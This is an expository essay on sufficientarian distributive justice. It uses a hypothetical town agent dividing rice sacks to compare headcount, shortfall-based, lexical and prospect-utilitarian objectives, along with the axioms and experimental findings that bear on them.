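Suppose the town has agreed on a threshold of 10 sacks of rice, which is what each of four residents who live alone needs to get through the winter. Ana has 9 sacks, Ben has 6, Cara has 2 and Dan has 30. The agent has 8 more sacks to hand out and may not redistribute what people already own. Ana, Ben and Cara are short by 1, 4 and 8 sacks, or 13 in total, so the agent can't bring everyone up to 10. Telling it to meet everyone's needs doesn't settle who should get the rice.

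With 20 sacks, the instruction would be clear enough. The agent would use 13 to bring everyone up to ten and have 7 left over, and what to do with those is a separate question. "Meet everyone's needs" covers several different objectives only when there is a shortage.

An agent that maximizes preference satisfaction would act differently in both cases. Suppose it measures satisfaction by what people would pay. Dan brews beer and would pay 3 coins for each extra sack, while the others can afford only 1 coin per sack. Giving Dan all 8 sacks adds 24 to the total, and any other division adds less. If the agent had 20 sacks, it would give Dan all 20.

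### Three formulas

Let x be the number of sacks a person ends up with. A designer could express the town's aim in at least three ways:

Headcount = number of people with x ≥ 10

Total shortfall = Σ max(0, 10 − x)

Squared shortfall = Σ max(0, 10 − x)²

The agent tries to maximize the headcount or minimize one of the shortfalls. The table compares some ways it could use 8 sacks.

| Final stocks (Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan) | Headcount | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall |
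|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 2, 30, with 3 sacks unused | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 10, 10, 5, 30 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 9, 6, 10, 30 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 9, 8, 8, 30 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 9, 6, 2, 38 | 1 | 13 | 81 |

To get the highest headcount, the agent gives Ana 1 sack and Ben 4. The other 3 sacks can't bring Cara up to ten, so the agent has no reason to give them to her rather than to Dan, or to give them out at all.

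Total shortfall applies the function min(x, 10) to several people at once. Each sack that goes to someone below their threshold reduces the total shortfall by one. The agent can divide 8 whole sacks among Ana, Ben and Cara in ten ways without giving anyone more than they need. All ten leave a total shortfall of 5, so the agent has to choose among them on some other basis.

With squared shortfall, the agent starts with Cara, because a first sack would cut her squared shortfall from 64 to 49, but Ben's only from 16 to 9 and Ana's from 1 to 0. Cara gets four sacks, which brings her level with Ben, and they share the other four equally. Cara and Ben finish with 8 sacks each and Ana still has 9, so none of them has enough.

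Squared shortfall is both satiable and diminishing, in Raz's terms. *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006) defends "weak sufficientarianism", a philosophical view with both properties. On this view, the priority we owe to a badly off person shrinks as she nears the threshold and reaches zero there.

The formula also affects which risks the agent takes. Suppose it can either give Cara 4 sacks for certain or toss a coin to decide whether she gets 8 or none. Four sacks would leave her below the threshold, so an agent that maximizes the expected headcount tosses the coin. Under total shortfall the two options tie, with an expected shortfall of 4 each. Under squared shortfall the agent gives her the 4 sacks, because the expected squared shortfall is 16 for the certain option and 32 for the toss. All three objectives are bounded, but only squared shortfall makes the agent cautious with people below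 the threshold.

### Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. Much of the current debate goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who proposed his "doctrine of sufficiency" in 1987 as an alternative to economic equality. He argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter whether some had more than others. Timmer (2021) explains in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* that, on Frankfurt's account, people have enough money when they are content to have no more, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content.

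Frankfurt gives an example in which equality is disastrous. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, and there are only forty units. If they share the food equally, each gets four and all ten die. If eight of them get five each, those eight live.

An agent using the headcount would save the eight. Total shortfall is 10 units whether everyone gets four units or two people get nothing, so an agent minimizing it might choose either. The sum of squared shortfalls is 10 in the first case and 50 in the second, so an agent minimizing that would share the food equally, and everyone would die.

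This objection to squared shortfall arises because the agent measures the wrong thing. Four units of food are useless in Frankfurt's example, but the formula counts them as most of what a person needs. If the agent instead measures each person's chance of surviving, with a threshold of 1, equal shares leave ten people short and unequal shares leave only two. All three formulas then favour saving eight people. For many needs, though, having nearly enough does help. In the earlier calorie example, a woman with 1,750 of the 2,000 kilocalories she needed was still fit for work on 28 days a month. A designer should therefore find out how much it helps to have nearly enough before choosing a formula.

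The usual objection to the headcount is that it abandons the worst off. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, Benbaji (2005) defends Frankfurt's doctrine but thinks reading it as a headcount is plainly unacceptable, because a headcount ignores how badly off people are when nobody can lift them over the line. Cara is in this position, and the agent could do much worse than neglect her. Suppose the agent had only 3 sacks but could move rice between Ana, Ben and Cara. Ana and Ben are short by 5 sacks between them, so the agent could raise the headcount from 1 to 3 by adding Cara's last 2 sacks to its own 3.

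Timmer traces the problem to an ambiguity in the idea that people below the threshold come first. The idea could mean giving priority to any benefit for someone below the threshold, or only to benefits that lift someone over it. On the second reading, prolonging a dying patient's life by a minute has no priority over a benefit to someone who is already well off.

Scholars disagree about whether Frankfurt himself wanted to maximize the headcount. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, say he did. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, think he used "enough" mainly as a test that a society passes or fails, separate from the question of how to rank policies in a society that fails it. If they are right, the town's agent can use Frankfurt's doctrine to decide when it has finished,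 but not how to divide 8 sacks.

### Several needs at once

So far, everyone has needed only rice. Suppose Ana also needs ten barrels of water, and that she has 14 sacks of rice but only 4 barrels. If the agent adds these up, she has 18 out of 20, and two more sacks of rice would seem to meet her needs in full. Doyal and Gough deny that one need can substitute for another in this way. To respect that, the designer can score each person by her worst-met need:

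score = min(rice / 10, water / 10)

Ana's score is 0.4. Two more barrels of water would raise it to 0.6, but no amount of extra rice would change it. The agent can then apply any of the three formulas to people's scores, with a threshold of 1.

Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, take a similar approach to the headcount. They start from observable consumption, such as food and clean water, and count a person as having enough only if she reaches the threshold for every good. They derive this rule from an axiom they call "complements", under which more water can't make up for a harmful loss of food.

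Scoring people by their worst-met need causes trouble when nobody can meet that need any better. If Ana has 6 sacks of rice and 4 barrels of water, and the town has no more water, more rice can't raise her score. The agent then has no reason to feed her, although she is hungry as well as thirsty. The designer can avoid this by having the agent compare worst-met needs first and, if they are equal, the next worst. Economists call this leximin.

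A single threshold for each good may also be too rigid, since a person could have enough with ten sacks of rice or with six sacks and some bread. Basili and colleagues allow a list of alternative bundles, and a person has enough if she has at least what one of them contains. They measure her shortfall as the number of steps to the nearest bundle. Counting steps works well for different ways of meeting the same need, but it treats a step in food as worth as much as a step in water.

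### What the axioms rule out

Economists often study such formulas by stating axioms, or general conditions on how to rank outcomes, and working out which formulas satisfy them. This can help a designer because a condition may be easier to judge than a formula. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) measures each person's well-being from 0 to 1 and proves that a complete and consistent ranking satisfies the following four axioms if and only if it is a headcount with some threshold.

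| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Making some people better off and nobody worse off never makes an outcome worse | Destroying Dan's spare rice for the sake of equality |
| Separability | The ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on the level of anyone who fares the same in both | Choosing between Ana and Ben by looking at how much Dan has |
| Prioritarian threshold | There is a level such that having everyone at it is better than having one person below it and all the others at some other shared level | Letting one person go short to make everyone else rich |
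| Absolute individual improvement | If A is better than B, then raising one person to the highest possible level in A can't make B better, whatever happens to that person in B | Letting the size of one person's gain decide whether it outweighs another's loss |

Total shortfall and squared shortfall satisfy the first three axioms, so only absolute individual improvement separates them from the headcount. Suppose plan A leaves Ben with 6 sacks and Cara with 8, while plan B leaves Ben with 8 and Cara with 2. Both shortfall formulas rank A higher, mainly because Cara gets much more under A. Now suppose Cara will inherit a huge store of rice under either plan. Only Ben is then short, and he gets more under B, so both formulas rank B higher. This change of ranking seems right, but the axiom forbids it. Alcantud and colleagues don't claim that their axioms are attractive, and they say that anyone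 who finds one of them unacceptable should reject the headcount.

They also show that the headcount conflicts with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one as long as the giver doesn't end up with less than the receiver. With a threshold of one half, the headcount ranks two people at 5/8 and 0 above the same people at 3/8 and 1/4.

Chambers and Ye derive the headcount from an axiom, "sufficientarian judgment", that sounds much kinder to the worst off. Suppose everyone has the same amount, and then Alice's share changes in a way that makes society worse. Under the axiom, no change to anyone else's share can then improve matters. It seems surprising that this leads to a rule that abandons Cara, but the proof is short. Suppose there were three levels of consumption, good, middling and bad, and everyone started at middling. If Alice drops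 to bad, the axiom implies that raising Bob to good is no improvement. But by separability, the value of raising Bob can't depend on how Alice is doing, so raising him is never an improvement, and good is no better than middling. There can therefore be only two levels, enough and not enough.

Chambers and Ye also consider a weaker axiom, under which Bob's gain can improve the outcome but never fully make up for Alice's loss. For two people, this leads to leximin, which gives priority to the worse-off person and doesn't treat everyone below a threshold alike.

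Bossert and colleagues want a rule that gives priority to everyone below the threshold and is also sensitive to how far below it they are. Their main axiom, absolute priority, requires that an outcome that is better for people below the line be better overall, whatever happens above it. This gives certain people lexical priority over others, and whether needs deserve the same priority over wants is a further question. Together with nine other axioms, it leads to a ranking in two stages. The first compares outcomes by the sum, over everyone below the line, of

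g(u) − δ

where u is a person's lifetime well-being, g is a function that rises more and more slowly as u approaches the threshold, and δ is a constant at least as large as any value that g takes below the line. A higher sum is better. If two outcomes tie, the second stage compares a similar sum for people at or above the line.

Squared shortfall fits the first stage, with g(u) = −(10 − u)² and δ = 0. Total shortfall doesn't fit, because its g is a straight line. The axiom it violates is a transfer principle. Under this principle, moving a sack from Ben to Cara is an improvement if both are below the line and Ben still has at least as much as Cara afterwards, but such a transfer leaves total shortfall unchanged.

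A larger δ adds a fixed penalty for each person who stays below the line. If the penalty is c, the agent minimizes

Σ [(10 − x)² + c]

over everyone below ten. With 8 whole sacks, a penalty below 4 still leads to 9, 8 and 8 for Ana, Ben and Cara. If the penalty is between 4 and 12, the agent brings Ana up to ten and leaves the other two at 8 and 7, in either order. Above 12, it brings both Ana and Ben up to ten and Cara gets the last 3 sacks. The headcount is the limit of this process as the penalty grows. A designer who thinks it matters a great deal to reach the threshold, but doesn't want to abandon Cara, could therefore choose a moderate penalty.

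The penalty jumps at the threshold, which matters if the agent's measurements are imperfect. Under the headcount, an error of a tenth of a sack can reclassify Ana from having enough to not having enough. *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, by Cato and Chung, compares sufficientarian rules with a form of utilitarianism that has no such jump, and connects continuity with Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. Bossert and colleagues can remove the jump by adding a transfer principle that applies even when the giver falls below the line, which also excludes the headcount as a limiting case.

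Another of their ten axioms, strong Pareto, requires that an outcome be better whenever someone gains and nobody loses. All three simple formulas violate it, because they attach no value to Dan's thirty-first sack. The second stage of the ranking exists partly to give such gains some value. But it also means the agent isn't finished once everyone has enough, since it can always improve the outcome by giving Dan more. If it is always possible to make somebody better off, no objective can be satiable and satisfy strong Pareto. To get an agent that stops, a designer has to drop the second stage and accept that the agent will have no reason to save Dan's spare rice from a fire.

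Bossert and colleagues designed their ranking to also compare populations of different sizes, such as those that different climate policies would produce. It ranks a town without Cara above the same town with Cara at 2 sacks, because everyone below the line contributes a negative amount. The simple shortfall formulas have the same defect if the agent counts only living residents, because Cara's death would reduce the total shortfall by 8. The designer can prevent this by fixing the list of people in advance and counting anyone who dies as having nothing.

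### How people divide too little

Axioms show what we accept when we adopt a formula, but not whether people would think the result fair. In *Needs-Based Justice*, Miller compares philosophers' proposals with experiments and surveys, and concludes that no single formula fits every case of scarcity.

People seem to treat needs differently from tastes. Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to divide grapefruit and avocados between two recipients. Some participants read how much vitamin each recipient could get from each fruit, and others read the same numbers as amounts of pleasure. In the vitamin version, most people chose the division that gave both recipients the same amount of vitamin. In the pleasure version, the most popular division had the highest total pleasure, although it gave one recipient twice as much as the other.

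This doesn't show which formula people would use for needs, because people disagree about how much to do for someone who is hard to help. Suppose Cara's roof leaks and half of any rice she receives goes mouldy. An agent that minimizes total shortfall now fills Ana's and Ben's stores first and gives Cara the last 3 sacks, so they finish with 10, 10 and 3.5. If it instead minimizes squared shortfall and gives out only whole sacks, they finish with 9, 8 and 5. Basili and colleagues also characterize a rule that reduces the largest shortfall first, which gives Cara all 8 sacks and leaves the three with 9, 6 and 6.

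Miller objects to each approach. Minimizing total neediness favours whoever is easiest to help, so if Alice's genes make her respond better than Bob to a painkiller, she gets it. Strict priority for the neediest can give almost everything to the worst-off person for a tiny benefit. Giving extra weight to greater needs, as squared shortfall does, avoids both extremes, but many small needs can still outweigh a large one. If a clinic could bring 65 people from 9 to 10 or one person from 2 to 10, squared shortfall would favour the 65. Miller's own example is a large number of minor headaches outweighing a kidney transplant.

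The experiments don't settle which approach is best. When dividing health care, people often prefer to leave everyone with equal unmet need. Applied strictly, this would mean treating neither of two patients who need the same operation if only one can have it. In other studies, people favoured divisions that gave everyone something, even when the recipients' claims were very different. But people don't always put the neediest person first if helping her would take a lot of resources, and many accept some form of triage, in which doctors give priority to patients they can save. The public is split fairly evenly on whether an urgent patient with uncertain prospects should get a scarce organ, while medical professionals put more weight on long-term survival.

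Some evidence also supports counting how many people reach the threshold. Arne Weiß, Alexander Bauer and Stefan Traub asked people to judge the justice of housing allocations when a household needed 1,000 units of living space for a decent life. Ratings rose sharply when a household reached that level. Miller finds this puzzling, because extra space usually matters more to people who are more cramped. He compares it to owing one person £200 and another £400 with only £200 to give. Clearing the smaller debt might be satisfying, but he can't see why justice would require it. He suspects that people gave high ratings because the threshold stood out. If so, the finding is weak support for adding a penalty for each person below the line.

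People care about some things that none of these formulas include. When resources are scarce, people give less to someone who caused her own need, for example by wasting what she had. In one experiment, participants wanted to give more medicine to a recipient who had contributed more to a shared task, even though he had no use for the extra and someone else went without. Bossert and colleagues' axiom of anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same if two people swap levels, excludes both considerations. Excluding them seems wise for an agent that hands out food or medicine, since it would otherwise have to judge how people came to be in need, but many residents would probably think the result unfair.

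Philosophers have tried to capture more of these judgements by combining formulas. Nicole Hassoun ranks policies by how much weighted need they relieve and by how many people they help, then combines the two rankings. Mark Siebel combines how well people's needs are satisfied overall with how equally they are satisfied. Miller replies that Siebel's formula still requires a weight for equality, and that the right weight seems to vary. In a medical emergency, we may accept triage and leave some very badly off people untreated, while in ordinary times we would care more about treating patients alike. If the weight changes with the circumstances, he thinks, we might as well admit that we are using several principles.

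The town could therefore tell its agent to use triage in a flood and squared shortfall in an ordinary winter. People give need more weight in an emergency, according to one of the studies Miller reviews. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a flood. If the agent makes that decision, it can favour Ana and Ben over Cara by declaring a flood.

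## Whether needs should always come before wants

Residents also want things they don't need, such as a bandstand, a wider road to the coast and better wine at the harvest festival. An agent that only minimizes shortfall gives these wants no weight, so it has no reason to build the bandstand even when everyone has enough rice. The council could add residents' preferences to the objective, but it would then have to decide whether any number of satisfied wants could make up for leaving Cara hungry and, if so, how many.

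### The case for strict priority

In *Meeting Needs* (1987), the philosopher David Braybrooke argues that public policy should put a population's needs before anyone's preferences, including the population's own. He calls this the Principle of Precedence. Citizens first agree on a list of needs and a minimum standard of provision for each, based on what people must have to act as parents, householders, workers and citizens. Preferences decide between policies only once those standards are secure. A council following this principle would check whether a proposal leaves anyone below a standard before considering how popular it is.

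Wiggins worried about planners adding up preferences. Suppose widening a road would save 20,000 drivers time worth 2 coins each, but the council would have to demolish the home of a woman who has nowhere else to live. She would give everything she has to keep it, which is 5,000 coins. The drivers' gains total 40,000 coins, so they outweigh her loss. Giving her loss extra weight only raises the number of drivers needed to outweigh it. If her loss counts ten times over, it comes to 50,000 coins, which the gains exceed once 25,001 drivers use the road.

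Wiggins proposed that a public project is unjust, as far as that goes, if it sacrifices someone's vital need for the lesser needs of any number of other people. The phrase "as far as that goes" means that other considerations could still justify the project, so his principle is weaker than strict priority.

The philosopher Roger Crisp defends strict priority, using a case that *Sufficiency or Priority?* calls "Chocolate to the Well Off". We can either relieve a few badly off people of serious pain or give very good chocolate to a huge number of well-off people. If we add up benefits, giving out the chocolate comes out better once enough people receive it, even if we give extra weight to the badly off. Crisp finds this unacceptable and concludes that any nontrivial benefit to people below a threshold should have absolute priority. He doesn't want to always put the single worst-off person first,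 because a tiny benefit to her would then outweigh any benefit to the second worst off.

*Sufficiency or Priority?* replies that other principles better explain our reaction to the chocolate. For example, we could hold that pleasures this small, however many there are, never outweigh serious pain. That would protect the people in pain without giving special importance to a threshold.

### Comparing needs first

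Philosophers call strict priority "lexical" because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Let S be the town's total shortfall and W a measure of how far residents' wants are satisfied. The agent ranks outcome 1 above outcome 2 if

S₁ < S₂, or S₁ = S₂ and W₁ > W₂

| Plan | Shortfall in sacks (S) | Wants satisfied (W) | Rank |
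|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 3 |

If a sack holds 50 kilograms, someone under plan C is short by 50 grams of rice, about one small bowl, but the agent still ranks C last.

Under strict priority for needs, wants affect the ranking only when two plans tie on needs. If the agent measures shortfall finely, two plans will hardly ever leave exactly the same positive shortfall, so in practice wants start to count when the shortfall reaches zero, where any number of plans can tie. If no level of health care is ever enough, as some critics of needs believe, the shortfall never reaches zero and wants almost never count. Strict priority therefore relies heavily on the claim that there is a point at which needs are fully met.

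A designer could instead make needs a constraint and tell the agent to satisfy wants as far as possible while keeping S = 0. Tesfatsion's *Fair Division With Uncertain Needs and Tastes* studies a rule of this kind for dividing a cake among people who each need a minimum amount. The rule requires enough cake to meet everyone's needs. In a winter with too little rice, no plan satisfies the constraint and the agent has no guidance, whereas an agent with a lexical ranking would still choose the plan with the smallest shortfall.

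### Why a single number can't express strict priority

A lexical ranking compares outcomes by needs first and uses wants only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that if both can vary continuously, no function can assign a number to every outcome so that higher-ranked outcomes always get higher numbers.

Suppose such a function U existed, and consider two levels of want satisfaction, 0 and 1. At any shortfall s, the agent prefers more wants satisfied to fewer, so U(s, 1) is greater than U(s, 0), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. At a larger shortfall t, both numbers must be lower than both numbers for s, since needs come first. The gaps for different shortfalls therefore never overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so we could give each possible shortfall a fraction of its own. We can arrange all fractions in a list, with a first, a second,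 a third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every number between 0 and 10. There are therefore more possible shortfalls than fractions, so U can't exist.

An agent built to maximize one number therefore can't follow strict priority exactly if shortfalls vary continuously. It can do so if they come in steps. Suppose the agent counts only whole sacks and W always lies between 0 and 1. Then

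U = W − 2S

gives the right order, because one more sack of shortfall costs 2 and no improvement in wants can add more than 1. If the agent counts in kilograms, the weight on S has to rise from 2 to 100, and if it counts in grams, to 100,000. The finer the scale, the larger the weight has to be. At any fixed weight, a small enough shortfall will lose to a large enough gain in wants.

A designer might give needs an enormous weight to be safe, but this can make the agent ignore wants entirely. Computers usually store such numbers to about 16 significant digits, so if the needs term is around 10¹⁶, adding 1 for a satisfied want doesn't change the total.

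The agent could easily store S and W separately and compare them in turn. It would then follow strict priority exactly, but, as with the headcount, tiny measurement errors could change its choice. Suppose it estimates a shortfall of 3.00 sacks under one plan and 3.01 under another, and each estimate could be wrong by 0.1. It will choose the first plan even if residents would vastly prefer the second. Cato and Chung want rankings to be continuous, with no sudden jumps, because of this sensitivity to error.

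Treating small differences as ties doesn't solve this. Say the agent ignores differences in shortfall below 0.1, and the plans are as follows.

| Plan | Shortfall (S) | Wants satisfied (W) |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3.00 | 1 |
| E | 3.08 | 2 |
| F | 3.16 | 3 |

The agent prefers E to D and F to E, because in each case the shortfalls count as equal and the preferred plan satisfies more wants. But it prefers D to F, because D's shortfall is smaller by 0.16, which is too large a difference to count as equal. These preferences form a circle, so whichever plan the agent has, it would rather have another. Rounding every shortfall to the nearest tenth of a sack removes the circle, but an error of a gram can still matter if it pushes a plan's shortfall across a rounding point.

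### When people put their own wants first

Griffin's scholars, who would rather extend their library than buy the exercise equipment they need, are a problem for strict priority even without uncertainty. If any of them is slightly below the threshold for health, the agent has to buy the equipment, however much they would all enjoy the books. Miller explains that utilitarians conclude that if the books would add more to the scholars' welfare, meeting needs is only one way among others of improving people's lives, and a strong desire can sometimes count for more than a need.

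This conclusion goes too far, because in Griffin's example the people who give up the equipment are the people who get the library. Suppose instead that the equipment would help injured quarry workers to walk again, while only the scholars would use the library. The scholars' love of books no longer seems enough to justify choosing the library. We can think that a person's needs come before other people's wants without thinking that they come before that person's own wants. People lose sleep to finish a novel or cycle through heavy traffic because they enjoy cycling, and few of us would want an agent to stop them.

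A designer could reflect this by letting people waive a need, so that a shortfall someone knowingly accepts doesn't count towards S. Each scholar could then give up her own claim to the equipment, but a majority couldn't give up the claim of a colleague with a weak heart. But the agent could also reduce S by persuading people to sign waivers, which may be much easier than helping them. The man who has stopped hoping for a dentist would probably sign at once. So a waiver should count only if the person could have had what she turned down.

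### Four ways to ask too much

In *Enough is too much*, Knight (2021) argues that strict priority is excessive even if there is a morally important threshold. Strict priority puts giving people enough, or as close to enough as possible, before every other aim in distributing benefits. Knight sets the threshold at 100 units of whatever matters, such as welfare or resources, and compares pairs of outcomes. In each pair, strict priority favours the outcome in the last column.

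| Objection | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of beneficiaries | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility | Saints at 200, sinners at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 |

In the first pair, one person loses 100 units so that another can gain one unit. The second outcome is more equal, but Knight points out that a defender of strict priority can't use this as a reason, because on that view equality matters only after everyone has enough.

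Crisp could answer that one unit is trivial and so has no absolute priority. Knight replies that this requires a line between trivial and nontrivial benefits. If a minute increase took a benefit over that line, the benefit would go from counting for almost nothing to outweighing everything above the threshold. Having several thresholds, as Doyal and Gough do for their intermediate needs, makes such cases more common, because a person can fall slightly short of any one of them.

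The force of this objection depends a good deal on what 99 units means. Taking 100 units from someone else to help the person at 99 seems absurd if she is slightly less healthy than the average Swede, but not if she is about to run out of insulin. A low threshold therefore makes strict priority easier to defend. But *Sufficiency or Priority?* explains that a defender may feel pressure to raise it, because a low threshold gives people who are only just getting by no more claim to help than people living in bliss. If the threshold is high, though, tiny benefits to fairly comfortable people below it outweigh any benefits to people above it. Doyal and Gough's optimum, the best level that any country has reached, is a high threshold, so it combines badly with strict priority.

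Knight's second objection works even if the group of ten grows to billions of people. He supports it with the case of an airport that can either overhaul a shabby terminal or replace it. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings, but building it would probably cause a few serious injuries, while the overhaul would cause none. Knight thinks building the new terminal is permissible.

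Many people have the opposite reaction to a well-known case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A man in a transmitter room is suffering electric shocks, and we can help him only by interrupting the World Cup final for a huge audience. Knight suggests that the case misleads us because we know who the victim is, while the viewers are an anonymous mass. That may be part of the explanation. But the man is certain to suffer, whereas each builder faces only a small risk, and someone could reasonably treat certain harm differently from risk.

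The third objection is about what people deserve. The saints in Knight's example work hard at socially useful jobs, while the equally talented sinners lounge about or burn down their own houses. He supposes that the saints deserve 200 units and the sinners 90. In the second outcome, the sinners get more than twice what they deserve and the saints only half. This is unfair, but much of the unfairness comes from giving the sinners 100 units more than they need. An agent that could bring the sinners to exactly 100 and leave the saints at 199 would have no reason to do anything worse. The objection is therefore strongest where help can be given only in large, indivisible amounts.

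Knight's fourth objection, which he thinks nobody had made before, is about how people share benefits above the threshold. Suppose one outcome leaves three people at 99, 200 and 200, and another leaves them at 100, 100 and 300. The totals are almost the same, but in the second outcome one person has three times as much as each of the others, perhaps for no good reason. Strict priority favours the second outcome because it lifts one person by one unit. If people are owed anything above the threshold, strict priority lets the smallest shortfall override it.

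### One patient and the whole budget

Strict priority sacrifices the most want satisfaction when a need is very expensive to relieve. Suppose the town has £20 million and everyone's needs are met except those of one patient with a rare disease. His shortfall is 1 on a scale of health, and each million spent on his treatment halves the remaining shortfall. Each million spent on parks, music and roads adds 10 points of want satisfaction. We can compare strict priority with two objectives that give his full shortfall a finite weight.

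| Priority of the need | Spent on the patient | Spent on wants | Shortfall left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1,000 points | £6 million | £14 million | 1.6% |
| Weight of 1,000,000 points | £16 million | £4 million | 0.0015% |
| Strict | £20 million | £0 | 0.0001% |

With a weight of 1,000, the first million spent on the patient is worth 500 points and the sixth about 16, but the seventh is worth only 8, so the agent spends it on wants. Making the weight a thousand times larger moves only another £10 million to the patient. Under strict priority, the agent would never stop spending on him. If the town's income doubled, he would get the extra money too, although the first £6 million had already removed more than 98 per cent of his shortfall.

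If doctors could instead cure him for £6 million, a strict agent would pay for the cure and spend the other £14 million on wants. Strict priority is expensive in the original case mainly because more treatment always helps a little but never cures him.

### Weaker kinds of priority

Knight suggests that people who care about thresholds should treat having enough as one important aim and weigh it against others. This avoids his four objections, but the designer then has to justify a weight as well as a threshold. A designer who gives people more weight the worse off they are has to justify only the weights.

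One version is the "weak sufficientarianism" of *Sufficiency or Priority?*, in which the priority given to the worse off shrinks to zero as they approach the threshold. This removes the sudden jump that makes Knight's first case look absurd. But the size and number of benefits still count at every level, so enough chocolate for the well off can outweigh relief from serious pain.

Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, objects to weighted views because they allow benefits to enough affluent people to outweigh a benefit to a deprived person. If a unit of benefit counts for 100 when it goes to a deprived person and 1 when it goes to an affluent person, then one unit each for 101 affluent people outweighs one unit for one deprived person. He thinks that even weighing the two against each other may show disrespect to the deprived person.

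His own view, "semi-strong sufficientarianism", uses two thresholds. People below the lower one are deprived, and people above the higher one are affluent, though their lives could still improve. He applies the view to justice between generations, where freeing one generation from deprivation has lexical priority over making another affluent. In all other cases, we have to weigh the competing claims. The town's agent could therefore never leave future residents hungry to buy better wine for rich residents today, but it might leave a few people slightly hungry if this lifted thousands of others out of barely comfortable lives.

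The view handles both the chocolate case and many of Knight's examples. But mixing the two kinds of priority can make an agent's ranking of its options circular. Suppose a unit of benefit is worth 100 to someone deprived, 10 to someone between the thresholds and 1 to someone affluent, and the agent can do only one of three things.

| Option | Who benefits | Units | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
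| G | A deprived person | 1 | 100 |
| H | People between the thresholds | 11 | 110 |
| I | Affluent people | 120 | 120 |

By weight, H beats G and I beats H. But G beats I, because freedom from deprivation has lexical priority over affluence. No function that assigns a single number to each option can represent this ranking. The designer could remove the cycle by capping the total value of benefits to affluent people at, say, 99. This works only if there is a smallest benefit to deprived people that counts, since otherwise enough chocolate for affluent people would outweigh a benefit to the deprived worth 98.

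### Bending the curve at the threshold

Hun Chung's "prospect utilitarianism" keeps everything in a single number. Cato and Chung explain that it adds up people's utilities, as ordinary utilitarianism does, but takes the shape of the utility function from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. The threshold is the reference point and has a utility of zero. Each extra unit above it adds less utility than the one before. Below it, utility falls steeply at first and then more gently, and losses count for more than gains of the same size.

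Tversky and Kahneman later estimated a function of this shape from people's choices between gambles. Applied to sacks of rice, it would be

u(x) = (x − 10)^0.88 if x ≥ 10

u(x) = −2.25 × (10 − x)^0.88 if x < 10

We can use it to divide the 8 sacks between Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan, who start with 9, 6, 2 and 30.

| Final stocks (Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan) | Total utility |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 5, 30 | 4.7 |
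| 9, 6, 10, 30 | 4.1 |
| 9, 8, 8, 30 | 3.4 |
| 10, 10, 2, 33 | 1.8 |
| 9, 6, 2, 38 | −5.1 |

The agent brings Ana and Ben up to the threshold and gives Cara the other 3 sacks. This fits Chung's claim that his theory always brings as many people as possible up to the threshold. The agent would also save eight of the ten people in Frankfurt's food example. Unlike the headcount, utility does not jump at the threshold. If Ana ends up with 9.99 sacks, her utility is −0.04, close to the zero she would have with 10.

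The agent's choice depends on how sharply the curve bends. If we replace the power of 0.88 with a square root, the agent still brings Ana and Ben up to 10, but it then gives Ana the next sack too, because it adds 1 for her and only about 0.4 for Cara. Ana already has enough and Cara is starving, so a want comes before a need.

Even the original curve does not strictly protect needs. Bringing Ana from 9 sacks to 10 adds 2.25. Giving one more sack to someone who has 30 adds about 0.61, so giving one each to four such people adds more than helping Ana. An agent would therefore neglect Ana if, for example, the road to her was so bad that delivering one sack to her cost as much as delivering four elsewhere. Wiggins's worry about adding up preferences applies to this theory as much as to ordinary utilitarianism.

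Davies defends thresholds against the charge that they make rankings jump. He accepts that outcomes alike in every morally relevant way should rank similarly, but says two outcomes can be close in welfare and still differ in another way that matters. In *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*, a 2023 draft of their comparison, Cato and Chung reply that a ranking can't be continuous across all relevant features unless it is continuous in welfare. In the 2025 version, they prove that continuity doesn't commit anyone to the view that only welfare matters.

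These points are correct if welfare and the other features can vary independently. But someone who believes in thresholds may say that having enough is one of the relevant features, and whether Ana has enough depends on how much she has. On that view, 9.99 sacks and 10 sacks differ in a relevant way. This defence seems weak for rice, because nothing much happens to Ana at the tenth sack. It is stronger for a dose of medicine that works only if the patient takes all of it.

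### How much weight people give to needs

Experiments can show how far people are willing to go for someone whose need is hard to meet. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked participants to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men. Jones got 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith got a smaller amount from either fruit. Smith's figures varied between groups. In another version, the first two sets of numbers described how much the men would pay for fruit they liked. Most participants were young applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem.

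| Smith's gain per fruit, compared with Jones's 100 per grapefruit | What each man gets if they gain equally | Chose equal gains: needs | Chose equal gains: tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 20 | 400 | 82% | 6% |
| 9.1 | 200 | 38% | Not reported |

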